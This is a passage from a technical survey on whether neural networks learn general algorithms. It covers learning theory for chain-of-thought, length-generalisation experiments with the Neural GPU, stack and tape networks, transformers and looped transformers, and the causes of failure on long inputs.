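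Two later papers improved this result. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Li (2026) proved that learning to reproduce a whole chain of steps takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one token, even though a single wrong token spoils the chain. But Li's learner is infeasible to run, because it has to consider all the combinations of chains that the rules could produce for the training inputs and the new input.

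*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieves the same bound for binary tokens with a simple majority vote. The learner draws several random samples from the training data and finds a rule that fits each one. These rules vote on every token. Each rule may err somewhere in a long chain, but different rules tend to err in different places, so the majority is usually right throughout. For a chain of a million tokens and 99 per cent confidence, 28 rules are enough.

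| Proof | Examples needed with visible steps | How the learner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | d log T | uses any rule that fits all the training chains |
| Hanneke and colleagues | d × d* | takes a vote among rules fitted to a few chains each |
| Li | d | compares all the chains that the rules allow |
| Altabaa and colleagues | d | takes a vote among rules fitted to random samples |

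The table assumes binary tokens and omits constant factors and the effects of the required accuracy and confidence. The quantity d* is a related measure of variety that can be exponentially larger than d.

All four proofs assume that the training chains contain no mistakes and that one of the rules under consideration produced them. Joshi's and Altabaa's learners also need a routine that finds a rule that fits the chains. Linear programming does this for threshold neurons, and filling in the table does it for Turing machines. For deep networks, gradient descent often fits the training data, but no general theorem guarantees that it will.

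### Who supplies the steps?

In Malach's proof, the training texts come from a predictor that already simulates the target machine, so someone must have the program or at least be able to carry it out. For language models, as Magen and colleagues describe, people write worked solutions or a more capable model generates them. Malach notes that long sequences of steps may be costly or impossible to obtain.

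Visible steps are most useful when a teacher can carry out a procedure but cannot state its rules. For example, someone could teach long division by demonstration without ever having written a program. If nobody knows a procedure, the learner has to search for one, and these theorems don't help with that search.

The steps must also include the machine's states, which play the same part as the symbols Eliashberg's robot speaks. The table-filling method would not work without the states. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much a learner could do with a few complete demonstrations and many plain answers.

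## Which general procedures have networks learned in practice?

A network that adds ten-digit numbers correctly may have learned to carry digits, or only patterns that work for ten digits. To find out which, researchers train a network on short inputs and test it on inputs longer than any it saw in training, where a real procedure still works but memorised answers do not. Success on the longer inputs is called length generalisation.

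A network's score depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. They can count correct symbols or only completely correct answers. A network that gets 99 per cent of symbols right may still make a mistake in nearly every long answer. They can report the average of several training runs, which shows how reliable the training is, or the best run, which shows whether training can find the procedure at all. Most choose the longer test inputs at random, but the hardest cases may be so rare that a random test misses them.

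### The Neural GPU

The neural Turing machines of 2014 copied sequences a few times longer than those in training. The Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, generalized to much greater lengths on arithmetic. Its memory is a grid four cells wide and as long as the input, with 24 numbers in each cell. The network writes the input along one edge of the grid, then repeatedly updates all the cells at once, each based only on the 3 × 3 patch around it. After as many rounds as the input has symbols, the answer appears along the same edge. The design resembles a cellular automaton such as Rule 110, except that training finds the rule and the cells hold fractions.

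Every cell uses the same small set of about 30,000 weights, so a longer input needs a longer grid but no new weights. For an input of n symbols, the network runs n rounds on a grid of length n, so the total work grows with n², which is enough for long multiplication.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits. The table shows the share of sums that each network got completely right.

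| Bits in each number | Neural GPU | Recurrent network with stacks | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Neural GPU also multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without error in tests, while the LSTM could not learn multiplication even at 20 bits. However, each result is the best of 729 training runs with different settings and starting weights. A significant fraction of the runs worked well at 200 bits, but usually only a few reached 2,000.

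In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made the Neural GPU train faster and more reliably. Their version learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000, and every trained model had less than 1 per cent error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training.

### Sums that a random test misses

Random tests of addition contain few long carries. In random binary numbers, the probability that a carry continues for k digits is about 2^−k. The longest carry in the sum of two random 2,000-bit numbers is typically about ten digits, so a network can pass many such tests without having to carry across 30 digits.

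*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) tested trained networks on addition with long carries. The networks got more than 99 per cent of random sums completely right, even when the sums were much longer than those in training, but they typically failed when a carry continued for more than about 20 binary digits. In decimal addition, where random sums produce even fewer long carries, most networks became unreliable when a carry continued for more than six digits. Adding examples with long carries to the training data, whose numbers had 20 digits, helped only up to that length. The networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30.

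Networks trained to multiply had similar gaps. One made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of random pairs of 100-digit numbers and correctly multiplied 2 by 2, but gave a wrong answer when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. A randomly chosen trained network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they were padded with zeros in this way.

These networks had learned something more general than a lookup table, since no table could cover random 100-digit numbers. But they had not learned the school method, which handles fifty carries in the same way as one. A test on longer numbers therefore needs specially built inputs as well as random ones.

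### Fifteen tasks graded by memory

Early experiments used different tasks and training methods, which made their results hard to compare. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, ran a much larger comparison, with 20,910 trained models and 15 tasks. They grouped the tasks by the simplest machine that can solve them:

- A finite automaton is enough for four tasks, such as checking whether the number of b's is even.
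- Four tasks need a stack, such as reversing a string.
- Seven tasks need a tape whose length is limited by the input's, such as writing a string twice or adding two binary numbers given one after the other.

Each network was trained on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on inputs of 41 to 500. The training data included correct answers but no intermediate steps. The score was the share of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, from the best run across ten random starts and several other settings. A score of at least 90 per cent counted as a pass. Guessing would score 50 per cent on most tasks.

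| Network | Finite-automaton tasks passed (of 4) | Stack tasks passed (of 4) | Tape tasks passed (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent networks largely match the theory. A plain network scored 62 per cent on reversal, and adding a stack raised this to 100. When the task was to write a string twice, the stack network got only 53 per cent of the symbols right, while the tape network got them all. The one tape task the LSTM succeeded at was sorting a string with five kinds of symbol, which requires only counting how often each one occurs.

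Delétang and colleagues also examined how some of the networks worked. On the even-or-odd task, the plain network's internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the latest symbol. Two states would have been enough, but the network was still clearly working as a finite automaton. On the reversal task, the stack network pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them all.

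The tape network could move one cell at a time and also had a built-in jump of exactly the input's length, which made duplicating a string much easier. It still failed at binary multiplication and square roots. The number of steps in long multiplication grows with the square of the input's length, but the network's step limit grew only in proportion to the length.

The transformers did badly even on simple tasks, and more training data did not help. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the positional encodings are the cause, because tokens beyond position 40 carry position values that never occurred in training. On reversal, first-layer activity looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. These were small transformers, each trained on a single task and required to answer without writing out any steps, so the result is a poor guide to what large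 language models can do.

### Copying a tape with small edits

Writing out the steps helps only if the model can follow its own steps on longer inputs. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) noted that each step of a Turing machine leaves nearly the whole tape unchanged. They therefore trained a transformer to copy out the tape repeatedly, with a small edit each time. Transformers with a suitable positional encoding were already known to copy sequences much longer than those they were trained on.

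To add 4324 and 139, the model writes the lines below. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark where the machine's head is. The parentheses hold the carry and the part of the answer found so far.

| Line | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | the problem |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 and a blank give 4 |
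| 4463 | the answer |

The transformer had 150 million weights and a window of 500 tokens. Some of its attention heads attended only to the last few tokens, and the others attended to the whole window without any information about positions. Hou and colleagues trained it on numbers of up to 50 digits. With 100-digit numbers, it got 98 per cent of additions exactly right, and about 97 per cent of multiplications by a one-digit or three-digit number. They also trained a model to carry out gradient descent step by step, fitting a simple equation to a list of data points. After training on lists of up to 50 points, its results for 80 points were correct to within a small rounding tolerance more than 95 per cent of the time.

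Hou and colleagues then generated ten random Turing machines with 5 states and 15 symbols and trained a transformer on each. The transformers predicted the next tape almost perfectly, even when it was two to three times longer than the tapes in training. But the transformers had to predict only a single step, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors could build up over many steps.

A copying transformer must find its place in the previous line. In the construction that Hou and colleagues analysed, it looks for an earlier occurrence of the last n tokens and copies whatever came next. If the same n tokens occur twice in the line, it may continue from the wrong place. Their proof that transformers can run such programs therefore assumes that no sequence of n tokens repeats. Random digits satisfy this for a long time, but a long row of 9's does not, so here too the guarantee doesn't cover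 structured inputs.

### Traces of a counter machine

Jiang and colleagues trained transformers to write out the steps of counter machines that recognise prime numbers or check powers of two, division, greatest common divisors or multiplication. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols. An answer counted as correct only if the model reproduced the machine's entire sequence of steps.

| Input | Accuracy, 1 to 100 symbols | 101 to 200 symbols | 201 to 300 symbols |
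|---|---|---|---|
| Unary numbers | at least 99.9% | at least 99.9% | at least 99.7% |
| Binary numbers, with relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary numbers, without positions | 64% to 95% | at most 0.4% | 0% |

The successful binary models had one layer, one attention head and vectors of 64 numbers. The models without positional information failed even though they were larger, with six layers.

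The unary results are weaker evidence than they look. In the multiplication task, a correct input consists of i a's, j b's and k c's, where k = i × j. Jiang and colleagues drew the letters at random, and a random string of 100 letters is almost never a correct multiplication, so the test barely measures whether the model could recognise one. For the binary tasks, they built correct examples and near misses, which makes the perfect scores stronger evidence. However, the relative positions come from the encoding they had designed for their universality proof, and the training data contained every step.

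### Feeding results back into the network

*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) treats the Neural GPU and looped transformers, which repeat their layers instead of writing out steps, as examples of the same idea. It reports that looped transformers generalise well to longer inputs when the number of rounds grows with the input. But somebody has to choose that number, and *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) argues that in realistic problems it is hard to estimate from something as simple as the input's length.

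The recurrent looped transformer avoids this choice by tying its extra steps to the tokens. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) split eight layers into two groups. The first group processes all the known tokens in parallel. The second takes one token at a time, and its final output for each token becomes part of its input for the next. A result can therefore pass through more layers as the text gets longer, although each token still goes through only eight.

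The experiments compared several ways of dividing the layers, with three random starts each. After training on strings of at most 40 bits, networks with the two best divisions determined whether 256-bit strings had an odd or even number of 1's with 100 per cent accuracy in every run. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. A harder task was to track the order of five objects through a series of swaps. After training on 32 swaps, the network with the best division gave the right final order after 256 swaps in 97 per cent of cases, compared with under 1 per cent for the ordinary transformer.

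Without the feedback, both scores fell to chance. When the network passed its result back only once every four tokens, its accuracy at telling odd from even was still 99 per cent at 64 bits, but its accuracy on 64 swaps dropped from 100 to 20 per cent. Four bits are probably much easier to process in a single pass than four swaps, because four bits have only 16 possible patterns, while four swap instructions have 11^4, or 14,641.

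This feedback makes training slow, because the second group of layers has to wait for each token's result. In one comparison, training steps ran more than four times as fast without the feedback. The tasks also need fairly little memory. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can track the swaps.

Correct answers to long problems may also come from a shortcut. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained looped transformers to follow chains of relations, such as going from a person to that person's employer and then to the employer's city. The training inputs had at most 12 tokens and were labeled only with the final answers. In one design, a fixed position held the current item, and each round fetched the next relation and applied it. They checked this by replacing the stored item with one from another example. The model then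 applied the next relation from the original example to the new item, even at steps beyond those in training.

That model had therefore learned a real loop. But on other problems, the models used regularities in the task to reach correct answers for long inputs without representing every intermediate result. The loop also broke down on very long chains. The stored items and the signals that marked the next relation both deteriorated, and the models rarely corrected their mistakes.

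### Training on random programs

Each of these networks learned one procedure or a few. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks on every kind of computable pattern at once. They generated random programs for a universal machine, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks to predict its output of up to 256 symbols, one symbol at a time.

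Short programs turn up more often than long ones in such a sample. The best predictor for this data is therefore a limited version of Solomonoff's weighted vote of programs. A trained network may approximate the vote without rerunning all the programs for each prediction.

Larger networks predicted better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. Transformers trained only on this data also became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues. But transformers that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained directly on those tasks with sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024. LSTMs did best on the longer sequences of another kind of data, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones.

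The universal machine only generated the data. The networks were not given the programs, so they learned to infer the rule behind a sequence, not to run a given program.

A low average error also leaves room for large errors in rare cases, as Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose a network predicts as well as the ideal learner except after one rare beginning, which has probability q. If it guesses the next N binary symbols after that beginning, its average loss rises by at most q × N bits. With q at about one in a million, it could guess a thousand times in a row and raise its average loss by only about a thousandth of a bit. For a program that always produces this beginning, all thousand predictions would be guesses. Li and Teng show that the largest possible extra error on a sequence grows exponentially with the length of its shortest program, while the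 extra error averaged over all programs stays small. They suggest adding training data for rare but important kinds of tasks.

When the Neural GPU is trained to add, long carries are so rare in random training data that getting them wrong hardly affects the average error. Gradient descent therefore does little to correct these mistakes.

### How far each network went

| Network | What it learned | What the training data showed | Longest training input | Result on longer inputs |
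|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU | binary addition and multiplication | answers | 20 bits per number | no errors found at 2,000 bits, but later versions failed on long carries |
| Recurrent network with a tape | duplicating strings, binary addition | answers | 40 symbols | 100% of symbols right, up to 500 symbols |
| Turing Programs | decimal addition | every step | 50 digits per number | 98% at 100 digits |
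| Jiang and colleagues' transformers | arithmetic checks on binary numbers | every step | 100 symbols | 100% at up to 300 symbols |
| Recurrent looped transformer | odd or even | correct outputs | 40 bits | 100% at 256 bits |
| Recurrent looped transformer | tracking swaps | correct outputs | 32 swaps | 97% at 256 swaps |
| Looped transformer with a fixed answer position | chains of relations | final answers | 12 tokens | about 94% right at the fourteenth step |

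The percentages are not directly comparable, because some are for correct symbols and others for correct whole answers, and some come from the best of many runs. The largest increase in length, from 20 bits in training to 2,000 in testing, came from the Neural GPU, which was trained on answers alone rather than shown every step. However, its grid and number of rounds suited arithmetic and grew automatically with the input.

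Tests of large language models that have had no task-specific training measure whether a model can carry out a procedure from a prompt. Qiao and colleagues and Lewandowski and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, but neither group's experiments required thousands of exact steps in a row.

### Failures of memory, precision and training

A network can fail on long inputs because it runs out of memory, because small numerical errors build up, or because training produced the wrong weights. These failures can produce similar scores but need different remedies.

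The context window limits the length of the numbers that Hou and colleagues' adder can handle. Each line it writes is an edited copy of the previous line, which must therefore still be in the window. For two 250-digit numbers, the first line has 501 symbols, which is more than the 500-token window can hold. A longer window would remove this limit, although the model might then fail for some other reason.

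Memory size is a less clear explanation for the LSTM's failure at reversal. Its 256 units, at 32 bits each, could in principle store 8,192 bits, far more than the 500 needed for the longest test string. But the LSTM did not learn a way to pack symbols into those units that worked for longer strings. A stack makes this much easier to learn, because pushing a symbol works the same way however many are already there.

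Failures of precision usually cause a gradual decline in accuracy. Delétang and colleagues saw slight drops on longer inputs even in some networks that passed, and attributed them to tiny errors in the states or the memory that accumulate with each step. Rounding a network's internal values during the test is one way to check for such errors, and it restored the accuracy of one of Joulin and Mikolov's stack networks. Designers can also build some rounding into the network. Price and colleagues found that cutting off extreme values in a Neural GPU with 128 filters raised the share of runs that generalised from 45 to 53 per cent, averaged over 13 tasks.

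Price and colleagues trained a Neural GPU on decimal addition from 1,121 random starts and measured the length of carry at which each network began to fail more than half the time. This length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94 per cent of the networks. It was at least 33 digits for another 5.5 per cent, and 112 for the best network. The best runs show that the architecture can represent a much better procedure than training usually found. They estimate that finding a network that can carry over 1,000 digits would take about 200 million runs, so trying more random starts would be a very slow remedy.
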